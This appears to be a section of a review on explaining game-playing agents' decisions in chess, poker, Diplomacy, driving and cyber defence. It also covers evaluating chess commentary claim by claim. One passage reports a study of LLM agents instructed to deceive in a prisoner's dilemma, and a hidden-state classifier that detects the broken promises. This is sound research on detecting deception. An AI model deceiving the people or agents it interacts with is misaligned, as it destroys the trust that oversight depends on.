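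A strategy with zero exploitability can fail to take advantage of a weak opponent. Timbers and colleagues point out that random play only ties, on average, with an opponent who always picks rock, although paper would win every round. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a formula for the amount a player forgoes, which here is a full point per round. An explanation of the agent's choice therefore has to make clear which opponent the agent prepared for, as in "I chose at random so that nobody could predict me" or "I chose paper because you always play rock."

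Noughts and crosses is closer to the problem of describing a strategy, because the strategy in Cui and colleagues' example is a short set of rules. Crosses moves second. It wins if it can, otherwise blocks, and otherwise prefers the centre, then a corner, then a side. These rules draw in the usual line, where the opponent starts in the centre, but they lose if the opponent starts in a corner and then takes the opposite corner. Crosses has taken the centre by then, and under the rules it next takes one of the two remaining corners. The opponent takes the last corner, which blocks the diagonal and creates two threats at once, and crosses can stop only one of them. Taking a side square instead of a corner would have saved the game. The rules sound sensible but don't provide for this reply.

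Exploitability is hard to apply to a whole game of chess. Computing it requires searching the full game tree, which is impossible at that size. We would also learn little from the result because, as Timbers and colleagues note, a strong chess agent with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as an agent that always resigns.

An opponent can instead be trained to beat one particular agent, and a test in Go shows how far such a best response can be from normal strong play. The agent was a version of AlphaZero that the researchers had trained themselves, and it won every game against two older Go programs. The trained opponent learned to keep playing until the board was nearly full, when both sides passed and the computer's scoring rules gave the opponent the win. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the same position as a win for AlphaZero. Until the end, the agent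 predicted that it was winning, so an explanation based on its evaluation would have described the game as won.

### Turning the engine's tree into text

Cui and colleagues set out to write descriptions that let a player recover an engine's moves both in the main line and outside it. Their procedure for a puzzle is:

1. Ask Stockfish for the player's best move.
2. Rank the opponent's legal replies with Stockfish and keep the best three.
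3. Ask Stockfish for the player's best answer to each of these replies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the puzzle ends, which is always after a move by the player.
5. Write the tree as JSON, a structured text format, and give it to a language model along with the position. The instructions ask for a description that another player could follow, and add "Keep it short and sweet".

The pruning in step 2 makes the method practical. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so in a puzzle of five plies the player could face 1 + 35 + 35² = 1,261 positions, even if they always play the engine's move. Keeping only three replies at each point reduces this to 1 + 3 + 9 = 13.

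Describing the tree in prose shortens it further. In the puzzle with the king capture, going from one reply to five increased the tree from 3 moves to 11, but only about doubled the length of the description. Some of this saving comes from cutting narration, which does no harm. But in longer puzzles, the language models sometimes left out whole branches, and a reader has no way to notice the omission.

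The researchers also tried giving the language model the puzzle's themes, such as "fork", instead of the tree or along with it. In another variant, the model criticized its own description and revised it up to three times.

### Following the reply the player handles worst

Many chess tests measure very little of a player's strategy. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), for example, requires only the best next move, so a player who finds it gets full credit even without knowing how to continue. Each entry in the *lichess puzzles* dataset contains a single line of moves.

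Cui and colleagues instead give the description to a player, who may be a person or a language model, and look for the reply that causes this player the most trouble. They call the method Tree-Expanded Puzzle Playing:

1. The player reads the description and makes a move.
2. The evaluator takes Stockfish's three best replies for the opponent.
3. The player answers each reply separately, and Stockfish evaluates the three resulting positions.
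4. The evaluator continues from the position that is worst for the player and drops the other two.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the puzzle ends. The final position determines the score.

In a five-ply puzzle, the player makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 decisions. The number of decisions grows in proportion to the puzzle's length, while the number of positions in the tree grows exponentially.

The score converts Stockfish's centipawns into a win probability with the Lichess formula. An advantage of three pawns, or 300 centipawns, gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × 300)), or about 0.75. Lichess uses this conversion because the same loss in centipawns matters more in an equal position than in a winning one. Losing 300 centipawns from an equal position lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.25, but losing 300 from an advantage of 900 lowers it only from 0.96 to 0.90. The curve comes from games between players rated about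 2300, so a beginner would not necessarily win three out of four games from a position scored 0.75.

This graded score avoids the problem with exploitability in whole games, since a player who makes a mistake in one branch loses only part of the score. However, the score is only an upper limit on how well the player does in the worst case, because the evaluator tries three replies out of perhaps 35, and an untried reply might be worse for the player.

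Cui and colleagues acknowledge that choosing replies by engine ranking assumes the player will respond perfectly. Against a player who makes mistakes, a trap that Stockfish ranks tenth may work better than its first choice, much as the odd endings in Go worked against AlphaZero. They do not discuss how the test also favors the descriptions. The evaluator takes its three replies from the same ranking used to build the tree, so as long as the player follows the engine's moves, the language model had already been given every reply in the test when it wrote the description. The scores therefore don't show whether a description conveys an idea that a player could apply to a fourth reply.

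### Results with language models as players

The main experiment used 100 Lichess puzzles and two OpenAI models as players, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. Each played every puzzle five times. For the results in the table, o3 wrote all the texts. The percentages show how much of the gap between unaided play and perfect play each kind of help closed.

| Help given to the player | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
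|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Theme names | 0.611 (−4%) | 0.320 (18%) |
| Text based on theme names | 0.648 (10%) | 0.475 (41%) |
| Text based on the tree | 0.813 (75%) | 0.580 (56%) |
| The same text after revision | 0.851 (90%) | 0.654 (67%) |
| The tree itself | 0.851 (90%) | 0.602 (60%) |
| Perfect play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Perfect play scores below 1 because winning a puzzle often means winning material without giving mate. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* calls an advantage of at least 600 centipawns "crushing", and 600 centipawns converts to a score of 0.90.

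For o3, the unrevised text closed (0.813 − 0.622) / (0.877 − 0.622) = 75% of the gap. The gain of 0.191 is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.036 without help and 0.037 with the text. The text's 0.038 shortfall against the raw tree is less certain because it is about the size of that variation. The puzzles and descriptions were the same in every run, so these standard deviations reflect only changes in the player's moves. They don't show how much the results would change with other puzzles or newly written descriptions.

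Theme names alone did not help o3 and gave gpt-oss-120b only a modest gain. A name like "fork" doesn't specify which piece to move or how to answer each reply. Text based on the names helped gpt-oss-120b more, but Cui and colleagues found that o3 had partly supplied moves from its own knowledge of chess. That knowledge is unreliable. In the puzzle with the king capture, both models used the theme names to recommend queen captures, although only the king could legally capture. Kim, Goh and colleagues' concepts made commentary more accurate, but commenting on a move already played is a different task from telling a player what to do next.

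Revision worked only when the model could judge its own text. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the descriptions, revising them lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678. In its revised text for the king capture, gpt-oss-120b called Black's position "essentially lost", although the tree it had received showed Black winning in every branch.

A smaller test used 50 positions from Xiangqi (Chinese chess). o3 scored 0.083 without help, 0.388 with a description and 0.453 with the raw tree, compared with 0.651 for perfect play. A player who looked up each answer in the tree should have come close to 0.651. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 treats the tree as a hint and still relies on its own judgement, which is weak in this game. Some of the gap between a description's score and perfect play is therefore due to the reader rather than the description.

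The researchers list this dependence on the player as a limit of their method. The same texts raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 0.385 and o3's by only 0.191, but they closed a larger share of the gap for o3, so which player benefited more depends on the measure. The method can therefore compare descriptions for one kind of reader, but not grade a description for all readers.

Both players are also weak by current standards. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard with few games per model, puts o3 at 1334, gpt-oss-120b at 681 at most, and a version of Gemini 4 released in November 2026 at 2243. A player that strong would solve more of the puzzles without help, so the test would show less difference between good and poor descriptions.

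### Thirty students

Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students, most of them with Chess.com ratings of up to 2000. Each student played 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics, ten without help, ten with the book's solution, and ten with a description that o3 had written from the tree. The researchers rotated these conditions so that every puzzle appeared in all three.

Students could not wait while Stockfish chose the next branch, so each played every position in the pruned tree. The researchers then scored the recorded moves twice, once with only the engine's top reply (the main line) and once with its three best replies. Scoring stopped at the student's first move in the chosen branch that differed from the engine's choice. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations.

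| Text the students read | Main line only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 (0.128) | 0.437 (0.133) |
| Solution from the book | 0.573 (0.121) | 0.531 (0.125) |
| Description by o3 | 0.604 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.124) |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The o3 text was ahead of the human-written text by 0.031 on the main line and behind it by 0.018 when the evaluator tried three replies. Cui and colleagues suggest that model-written text conveys the main line well but may be worse than human-written text at conveying the variations. They report no significance test, and the differences are too small to be more than weak evidence.

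If the standard deviations describe variation among the 30 students, each average has a standard error of about 0.125 / √30 = 0.023, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.032. The lead of 0.031 is then about one standard error and the lead of 0.018 about half of one, and differences of that size often arise by chance. The paper does not give the figures for a paired analysis, which could be more precise because the same students read both kinds of text. The evidence that having any text helps is much stronger. With three replies, the book's solutions raised the score by 0.094 and o3's descriptions raised it by 0.076, both between two and three standard errors.

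The reversal might still be real, because both columns come from the same recorded moves. Going from one reply to three lowered scores by 0.091 with the o3 text, 0.042 with the book's text, and only 0.015 for students without help. But the early stopping could produce part of this pattern. If a student gets the first move wrong, scoring ends before the opponent replies, so the student has the same score in both columns. When a text gets more students past the first move, the extra replies can lower more students' scores.

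In the printed example, White gives up the queen on d5 and wins it back with a knight fork. The book explains this in one sentence and covers only Black's capture of the queen. The o3 text calls the knight on d5 a pawn, but it covers the capture and two other replies, which doesn't fit the idea that o3's text leaves out variations. If students do handle variations better with the book's solutions, the reason may be that a short statement of the idea is easier to use at the board than a list of moves.

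When o3 played the same puzzles, it did better with its own text in both tests, by 0.076 on the main line and by 0.031 with three replies. The researchers conclude that models and people may benefit from different descriptions, which would make language models doubtful substitutes for human readers. The caution is sensible, but the evidence that the two differ is weak. Students and o3 both did better with o3's text on the main line, and both differences are small with three replies.

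### Playing well without knowing why the engine chose

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the strategy well enough for a player to choose the intended moves. This definition covers what the engine would play but not how it chose, and the tree likewise records Stockfish's preferred moves without the search that produced them.

The tree also branches on the opponent's moves but contains only one move for the player at each point. A writer can use it to describe what the player should do after each reply, but not to explain why the player's other moves are worse. Press and Golubev require an explanation to distinguish one candidate move from another, so by their standard such a description is closer to a set of instructions.

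Even plain errors about the board may not affect the score. In the puzzle with the king capture, both models' first descriptions said the king takes a knight on d6, but the piece is a rook. The notation in the tree gives the square of a capture but not the captured piece, so the models had to work out the piece from the position and got it wrong. A player who follows either description still makes the right move and loses nothing.

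A tree can describe an agent's decision more directly if it comes from the agent's own search. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, built an agent for a two-player strategy game in which each side buys troops to attack the other's bases. Before each wave, the agent considers 20 actions against 10 by the opponent, predicts the outcome of every combination, and then repeats this from each predicted outcome with 5 actions against 3. That gives up to 200 × 15 = 3,000 final positions, too many to read, so the interface first shows only the main line and lets the user expand other actions and replies.

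Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours examining games that the agent had lost. In one tree, they found that the agent had predicted a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. In another, it had predicted troops of a type that the opponent had no buildings to produce. These errors were part of how the agent evaluated its actions. A tree of a strong engine's best moves would not contain them, so a description written from that tree would give good advice for the game but leave out what was wrong with the agent. The study had no comparison group, and the users knew the agent well, so it is unclear whether other people could find such errors.

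## Hidden information and several rivals

A tree with one planned answer to every reply can describe a chess strategy because both players see the whole board. A poker player sees only part of the state, and a good poker strategy often involves choosing actions at random, so sometimes there is no reason why the agent bet on a particular deal.

### A bluff worth as much as a check

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced poker to two players and three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either bets another chip or checks (passes). After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the chip already in the pot. After a check, the second player either checks too or bets, and if the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If nobody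 folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose the agent moves first and holds the jack, the worst card. An opponent who plays optimally always calls a bet with the king and calls with the queen one time in three.

- If the agent checks, it loses one chip whichever card the opponent has, because it folds to any bet.
- If the agent bets against the king, it loses two chips. Against the queen, it loses two chips a third of the time and wins one chip otherwise, for an average of zero. The two cards are equally likely, so the bet also loses one chip on average.

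More generally, if the opponent calls with the queen with probability q, then

value of betting − value of checking = (1 − 3q) / 2

This is zero when q is 1/3. Betting may make the queen fold, which checking cannot do, but the risk of losing a second chip cancels the benefit. "I bet to make the queen fold" would be just as good a reason to bet with every jack, yet an optimal agent checks with most of them.

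The agent's bluffing rate needs explaining. Kuhn found that the first player has a family of optimal strategies, in which it bets the jack with any probability from 0 to 1/3 and the king three times as often. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on learning to exploit weak poker play, uses the version that bets every king and one jack in three as its reference strategy.

With this ratio, a quarter of the agent's bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls with the queen wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding. The opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. If the agent bet every king and every jack, half its bets would be bluffs. The opponent should then call with every queen, and each bluff would lose two chips.

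In Kuhn poker, the first player can play optimally without ever betting the jack or the king in the first round, so "good players have to bluff sometimes" is too general an explanation. Kuhn also showed that the first player should never bluff if the bet is more than the initial stake but less than twice it.

### What a faithful sentence would contain

A faithful explanation of the bluff might begin, "With the jack, I bet at random one time in three, and this was one of those times." It could add, "I bet three times as often with the king, so an opponent with the queen does equally well by calling or folding."

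The first of these sentences describes the computation behind this bet. The second gives a fact about the game that shows why the frequency is a good one. That fact may not describe anything the agent computes during play, since an agent can look up its probabilities in a table. The agent's training could still be relevant, because methods that search for an equilibrium keep adjusting the frequencies while either player can gain from a change. Training could not explain why Leela's knight went to g3, but it could help explain a random bluff, where there is little to explain beyond the agent's general tendency.

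A psychological reason for an agent's bluff, such as wanting to frighten the opponent, would usually be a rationalization. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes its agents' bluffing as a by-product of optimal play rather than an attempt at manipulation. Language models may still give psychological reasons because of what people write about poker. According to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), forum posts and coaching examples mostly cover memorable hands or ways to exploit an opponent's mistakes. A language model can therefore give a plausible reason for one bet but be wrong about how often to bet across all hands.

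Some bluffs have a reason specific to the opponent. If the opponent calls with the queen only one time in five, betting the jack is worth 0.2 chips more than checking, and the agent should always bet. An agent that had estimated this calling rate could truthfully explain, "I bet because you fold too many queens." The same explanation from an agent with a fixed equilibrium strategy would be false, even if the opponent folded too many queens.

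Even a reader who knows this strategy perfectly can predict the action with a jack only two times in three, so a test of these explanations should have readers estimate how often the agent takes each action instead. The observed frequency over 100 hands with a jack has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so checking an estimate closely enough to distinguish 33% from 30% takes about 1,000 such hands.

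### Friends and enemies in Diplomacy

When there are more than two players, one player's loss is not always another's gain. In Diplomacy, seven powers compete for territory in Europe before the First World War, and all move at the same time. Austria and Turkey may both benefit from holding back Italy and later attack each other. An explanation of Austria's move therefore has to cover whom the move helps, whom it harms and what the other powers may conclude from it.

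Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2025), developed three kinds of explanation for games that combine cooperation and competition. They tested them on no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot exchange messages and can signal only through their moves. The methods use the agents' policies and a value estimate for each power. For a move by Austria, they work as follows:

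- *Expected utilities.* Simulate the next turn many times with Austria's move fixed, while the other powers follow their policies. For each power j, average R_j + γV_j(s′), where R_j is its reward during the turn, V_j(s′) is its value in the resulting state, and γ discounts the future.
- *Probable actions.* In the same simulations, find the action that each of the other powers chose most often.
- *Shared interests.* Simulate again, this time letting Austria follow its policy too, and calculate the correlation between every two powers' results. A positive correlation suggests that they can cooperate, and a negative one that they are in conflict.

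In one example, Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople while attacking Venice. The correlations show a conflict between Austria and Italy, and the expected utilities show the move is good for Turkey and bad for Italy. Because Turkey and Italy can both see the move, Orner and colleagues interpret it as a signal of friendliness to Turkey and hostility to Italy.

This is a reasonable way to approximate a signal, but it measures how the move changes Italy's prospects, not what Italy concludes from it or whether Austria meant to send a message. The results also depend on the policies assumed for the other powers. The correlations can be misleading because if Austria and Turkey both gain whenever Italy does badly, their outcomes will be correlated even if neither helps the other.

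The Diplomacy agent's policy is a neural network that does not run these simulations itself, so they show what to expect from a move, not how the network chose it. Orner and colleagues display the results as heatmaps and arrows. Explaining them in words would require another step, which could introduce its own errors.

To check the correlations, the researchers showed 30 positions to a strong player and an intermediate one. In each position, the players took the role of one power and named its main friends and enemies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlations scored 0.74 for the strong player's choice of enemies, while a random ranking scored 0.55. For friends, the correlations scored only 0.66, and a random ranking scored 0.58.

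The researchers then recruited 26 people who knew the rules and excluded three who failed basic checks. Each participant saw three positions, each with a different type of explanation. Every position came with two strategies, one of which had a higher expected utility. The table shows how often participants changed their answers in the expected direction after reading the explanation.

| Explanation | More willing to play the better strategy | Less willing to play the worse one | Higher rating of own understanding |
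|---|---|---|---|
| Probable actions | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Utilities and shared interests | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| All three | 65% | 57% | 41% |

All these changes except the 23% were statistically significant. Some of the effect on willingness follows from the design, because the "better" strategy was the one with the higher expected utility, and two of the three explanations showed the utilities. But the explanation that showed only the probable actions had a similar effect. The last column is weaker evidence because participants rated their own understanding of how a strategy would affect friends and enemies, and nobody tested that understanding.

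A second study used a game in which three language-model agents, suspected of a robbery, exchange private messages and then declare each other guilty or innocent. The researchers analysed answers from 33 of 38 computer science students. The explanations led the students to favour the better of two messages in 73% of cases, and to change their view of which agent was friendlier in the expected direction in 59%. The students' ratings of their own understanding rose in only 30% of cases.

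Orner and colleagues left out probable actions in this study because each agent's most likely text sometimes led to outcomes that were unlikely when the agents wrote with normal randomness. Poker would have a similar problem. The most probable action with the jack is a check, so an explanation that listed only that action would never mention a bluff.

### Letting a language model question a simulator

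Orner and colleagues decided in advance what to simulate, whereas Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model choose. Their system, AXIS, gives the model four commands for a traffic simulator: add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently, or look up what one was doing. The model can use up to ten rounds of commands before it writes its explanation.

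In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. A user asks why. The paper's example includes four requests:

1. Look up vehicle 1 at time 40. It was moving into vehicle 0's lane.
2. Remove vehicle 1. Vehicle 0 now stays in its lane, so it changed lanes in response to vehicle 1.
3. Keep vehicle 0 in its lane. The result is worse for safety and efficiency.
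4. Look up vehicle 2 at time 60. It was giving way, and the model concludes that it had no influence.

The model then explained that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave nearly the opposite reason, that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

Removing vehicle 1 is a good test of whether it mattered, provided the simulator runs the same policy as the real agent. The test is like removing the g2 pawn from the board to see whether Leela's preference changes. Both show that the action depends on something, but not how. The conclusion about vehicle 2 has weaker support, because the model looked up what that vehicle was doing but did not remove it.

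Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations and used them to predict what the vehicles would do. The average grade for correctness was 0.23 to 0.64 points higher, on a five-point scale, for AXIS's explanations than for those written without the simulator. Predictions of a vehicle's goal improved for four of the five models, by 14 to 23 percentage points. Predictions of its next action improved for two models and got slightly worse for three, though the standard errors are about 10 points.

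These comparisons give AXIS an advantage. It produced an explanation after each round, and the researchers used the one that Claude had graded highest for correctness and general quality. A user would not know which round to choose.

The driving scenes are also not strictly adversarial. The vehicles have their own goals and can get in each other's way, but none benefits from another's failure. Using the method against an opponent would require a simulator with a good model of that opponent's policy. The language models' mistakes would probably matter more too, for example in poker, where players face strange behaviour and hidden information on almost every hand. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored the behaviour. When a building hid a vehicle, they either missed that vehicle's influence or assumed that all the other vehicles were hidden.

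### Broken promises

An agent that talks to its rivals may have reason to mislead them. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of the language model Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. After choosing an action, each agent sends a message that the other can read before the next round. The game reverses 10% of the chosen actions, so an agent can break a promise by accident.

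Some agents were told to be deceptive. After promising to cooperate, they defected 83% of the time, compared with 1% for agents with neutral instructions. The neutral agents' messages carried 0.49 bits of information about their next action, about half of what a reader would need to predict an evenly balanced choice, while the deceptive agents' messages carried 0.02 bits.

The researchers also tried to distinguish promises that a deceptive agent chose to break from promises that were broken because the game reversed the agent's choice. They trained a classifier on the agent's hidden state when it stated its choice, before any reversal. The classifier separated the two kinds perfectly, scoring 1.00, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used facts from the prompt, such as earlier actions, scored 0.76, and one that used the text of the messages scored 0.65.

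Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds with a promise were accidental cases, or about five for each of the five test sets. Even if a classifier gets 25 independent cases right, its true error rate on such cases could be about 11%. The 25 cases also came from one fairly small model with instructions to deceive, so they provide little evidence about agents that start deceiving on their own.

The classifier may have scored perfectly simply by detecting the model's coming choice, rather than anything specific to deception. It read the hidden state just before the model output its choice, and that state has to determine whether the model cooperates or defects. The promise also came earlier, so the result cannot distinguish a lie from a change of mind. A better test would read the hidden state while the agent writes the promise. Denamganaï tested a natural language autoencoder for a Gemma model of the same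 size, so researchers could also check whether the autoencoder's descriptions mention a planned defection.

The deceptive agents' private reasoning did not help either. A classifier based on its words and word pairs scored 0.50, no better than chance. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.36 to 0.65, and a careful reader might notice something that word counts miss.

False messages can harm the other players when a game has several players. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them. The benevolent agents' average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a liar by defecting, but in the shared-resource game, the others cannot withhold the benefits from the liar alone.

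### When the opponent reads the explanation

An agent can also lose points by giving a truthful explanation that its opponent reads. In Kuhn's game, the agent can safely publish its whole strategy, including that it bets one jack in three. With optimal play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, and no opponent can increase that loss by knowing the probabilities. But if the agent reveals during a hand that it is betting with the jack, the opponent will call with every queen, which raises the agent's average loss on the bluff from one chip to two. The agent must therefore wait until the hand is over to explain the bluff.

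Agents that follow fixed rules usually lack this protection. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, measured how much a challenger gains from knowing an opponent's strategy. The opponents were 20 programs that play four computer games, including BattleSnake and the robot-fighting game RoboCode. Five language models each wrote programs to beat them, with five rounds to improve their attempts. They worked with one of three kinds of information:

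- only the rules of the game
- a reconstruction of the opponent's program that a language model had written after watching it play
- the opponent's actual program

Over 540 runs, every model won more often with the reconstruction than with only the rules, and most often with the actual program. Models that did poorly without help gained the most, while stronger ones often found a good counter-strategy without it. So even an inaccurate account of an agent can help its opponent. Keeping the account secret protects the agent only partly, because the opponent may be able to reconstruct the strategy by watching games. In the main reconstruction test, on 75 programs in five games, language models closed 34% to 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the target.

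The challengers received code for the whole strategy, not an explanation in words of one decision. Another of Rahmani and colleagues' experiments suggests that how much a description in words reveals depends on the reader's ability. They replaced the game records with written summaries and asked models to reconstruct the programs. GPT-5's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.16 from the records. The error of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.23 to 0.35, which was no better than picking programs at random.

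The target programs did not adapt to their opponents or try to hide their strategies. An agent that changed its play after a disclosure would probably lose less.

The risk of disclosure gives an agent's owner a reason to choose explanations selectively. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) discusses this problem in decisions about people. A bank that rejects a loan application has little interest in giving the applicant grounds to challenge the decision. It can also choose among many explanations, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. Bordt and colleagues applied four common explanation methods to one model's prediction about the same person, and the methods gave different results for which facts had mattered most. A bank could choose the method that produces the explanation hardest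 to contest, and the applicant would have no way to notice.

Their argument concerns methods that rank or change facts such as income and age, but it also applies to text about games. "I bet to make you fold queens" and "I bet to balance my kings" can both be true of an optimal strategy, and the agent's owner can publish whichever helps the opponent less. The owner has less freedom if someone can test the agent on altered positions, though an opponent usually can't. An explanation of Leela's choice that left out the g2 pawn would look incomplete to anyone who could remove the pawn and run the network again. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this much access should test the decisions directly and has little need for the owner's explanation.

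They also note that a provider has more reason to be truthful in a long relationship, since people who discover a false explanation will trust the next one less. This fits the prisoner's dilemma experiments, where the deceptive agents' partners stopped cooperating and both sides did poorly.

### Explaining a cyber-defence decision

In cyber defence, the explanation is for an operator who has to decide quickly whether to let an automated system disconnect a computer. The opponent is the attacker, who may be altering the logs that the system relies on.

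*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system that chooses among 18 actions, such as collecting evidence, blocking traffic and isolating a machine. A causal model learned from past logs restricts which actions are allowed at each stage. Two policies then evaluate the allowed actions. The "Blue Team" favours stopping threats, while the "Red Team", which does not represent the attacker despite its name, challenges disruptive actions that lack evidence.

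The operator sees the actions the two policies prefer, the evidence for and against them, how much the policies disagree, and the likely costs. The system also calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score:

score = w₁ · clarity + w₂ · completeness + w₃ · confidence

The weights add up to 1. Clarity is higher when a few features account for most of the recommendation and small changes to the input do not change the ranking of the actions. Completeness depends partly on how many similar situations the system has seen. Confidence is higher when the value estimate is stable and the two policies agree. If the score is too low or the policies disagree too much, the system leaves the decision to a person.

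Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public collection of network traffic recorded in a laboratory. The system mistook harmless activity for an attack 1.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the best of three other systems. This is a large improvement in detection, but it does not show whether the explanations are accurate.

The researchers did not test whether the explanations were faithful. A basic test would be to change a log entry that the explanation cites, then one it does not mention, and see which change affects the recommended action. The researchers report that high scores coincided with strong causal evidence and agreement between the policies, but the score is partly calculated from that agreement, so part of this result is to be expected. They leave to future work any measurement of how operators use the explanations, such as how often operators overrule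 the system.

Such a test would be particularly useful when an attacker has altered the logs. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad acknowledge that the two policies may share blind spots. If false log entries led both to the same wrong decision, their agreement would raise the score, and the system could isolate a healthy machine without asking the operator.

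## Checking an explanation's claims against the game and the agent

An explanation of a move can mix true and false statements, and a single score for the whole text does not show which statements are false. Several research groups therefore split the text into *atomic claims*, single statements they can check separately. "The knight draws the h-pawn away, and the rook mates on h6" contains at least three: the knight move gives check, White has to capture with the h-pawn, and the rook move that follows is mate. A chess program can verify all three against the game. To test whether they influenced the agent's choice, an experimenter has to change the position and run the agent again.

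### Why overall scores miss false statements

Researchers long scored commentary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human comment on the same move, but this works badly for chess. If the correct comment is "The rook mates on h6", the false comment "The rook mates on h5" shares almost every word with it, while another correct comment, about the white king's lack of escape squares, might share hardly any. Kim, Goh and colleagues compared several overlap scores with the players' ratings from their commentary study. The correlations with correctness were between 0.04 and 0.17, and those with completeness were negative, so texts closer to the human comment tended to be less complete. The human comments were also a poor standard, since they came from forum users, averaged 16 words and scored only 0.30 out of 1 for completeness.

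Kim, Goh and colleagues proposed a language model as the judge instead. Their method, GCC-Eval, grades a comment from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and gives the judge an engine's evaluation to help with the first two. The final score averages the possible grades s by the probability p(s) that the judge assigns to each:

score = Σ s · p(s)

If a judge gives a 90% probability to a 5 and 10% to a 4, the score is 4.9. These scores matched the players' ratings better than word overlap did, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.56. However, none of the four grades measures correctness.

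*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar and colleagues, August 2026) includes a commentary that GCC-Eval scored 4.9 out of 5, although two of its three main claims were wrong and it missed every key idea experts had identified. To see how common this was, Hebbar and colleagues scored 1,948 commentaries with GCC-Eval and with their own claim-by-claim method, ACT-Eval. By ACT-Eval's count, at least half the checkable statements were false in 451 of the commentaries. GCC-Eval still gave a third of these a relevance score of 4 or higher.

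GCC-Eval gave high relevance grades to 96.9% of all commentaries by GPT-5.4 without chess tools, and to the same share of its mostly false ones. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.2% of all commentaries and 92.3% of the mostly false ones. The grades could therefore distinguish a fluent model from a clumsy one, but not a model's accurate commentaries from its inaccurate ones.

This is a further reason to give more weight to the chess players' ratings of LLAMIA's commentary than to GPT-4o's grades.

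### Splitting chess commentary into claims

ACT-Eval has three stages, and GPT-5.4 does the language work in each:

1. *Split.* The model breaks the commentary into atomic claims and, where necessary, breaks these into smaller sub-claims. Each claim has to include the moves that lead to the position it describes. "The rook mates on h6" is false on the puzzle's current board, where the h-pawn blocks the column, and true after the knight sacrifice and the capture.
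2. *Check.* The model has to call at least one chess tool before it gives a verdict. There are more than 15, which look up pieces and legal moves, list attackers and defenders, test whether a column is open, play out a sequence of moves, or ask Stockfish to evaluate a move.
3. *Match.* The model compares the commentary with a list of ideas taken from expert annotations of the same move, and counts how many it covers.

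In one worked example, a queen moves from b1 to e4. According to the commentary, the move centralizes the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to invade along the e-file. The first sub-claim passes because the tools show that the queen has moved to e4. The second is false because b4 is not in the list of squares the queen attacks, even though it is on the same row as e4. The third is also false because a pawn on e5 blocks the file. A single false sub-claim is enough to make the whole claim count as incorrect, so this claim does.

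ACT-Eval reports three main measures:

- *Factual precision* is the share of checkable claims that are entirely correct. A related figure, the error rate, is the share of sub-claims that are false.
- *Atomic recall* is the share of the experts' ideas that the commentary covers.
- *Move-quality F1* measures how well the commentary identifies bad moves. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of moves called bad that really are bad, and R is the share of bad moves that the commentary calls bad.

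A second example shows why accuracy is not enough. Black's queen gives check on h4, White's king has to go to g1, and Black's rook then captures a bishop on g2 with check. The rook's move opens a diagonal along which Black's queen can take White's queen on e7. One commentary explains all this and gets a recall of 1. Another correctly praises the check and describes a strong attack but never mentions the rook capture. Its recall is 0, although Hebbar and colleagues consider its claims defensible.

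ACT-Eval's checking rules also limit what a good score means. The tool accepts "threatens X" whenever X is a legal move, even a pointless one. When a plan depends on unspecified opposing moves, the tool tries three versions with random legal replies. A claim that a player "can" do something passes if it works in at least one version, so a plan that a sensible opponent would stop can pass. The tests in which players follow a description against Stockfish's best replies are stricter on this point.

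The instructions also tell the model to discard statements about a player's state of mind, such as what "Black intended". This makes sense for checking facts about the board, but it removes many of the statements offered as explanations of why an agent moved.

### What ACT-Eval found

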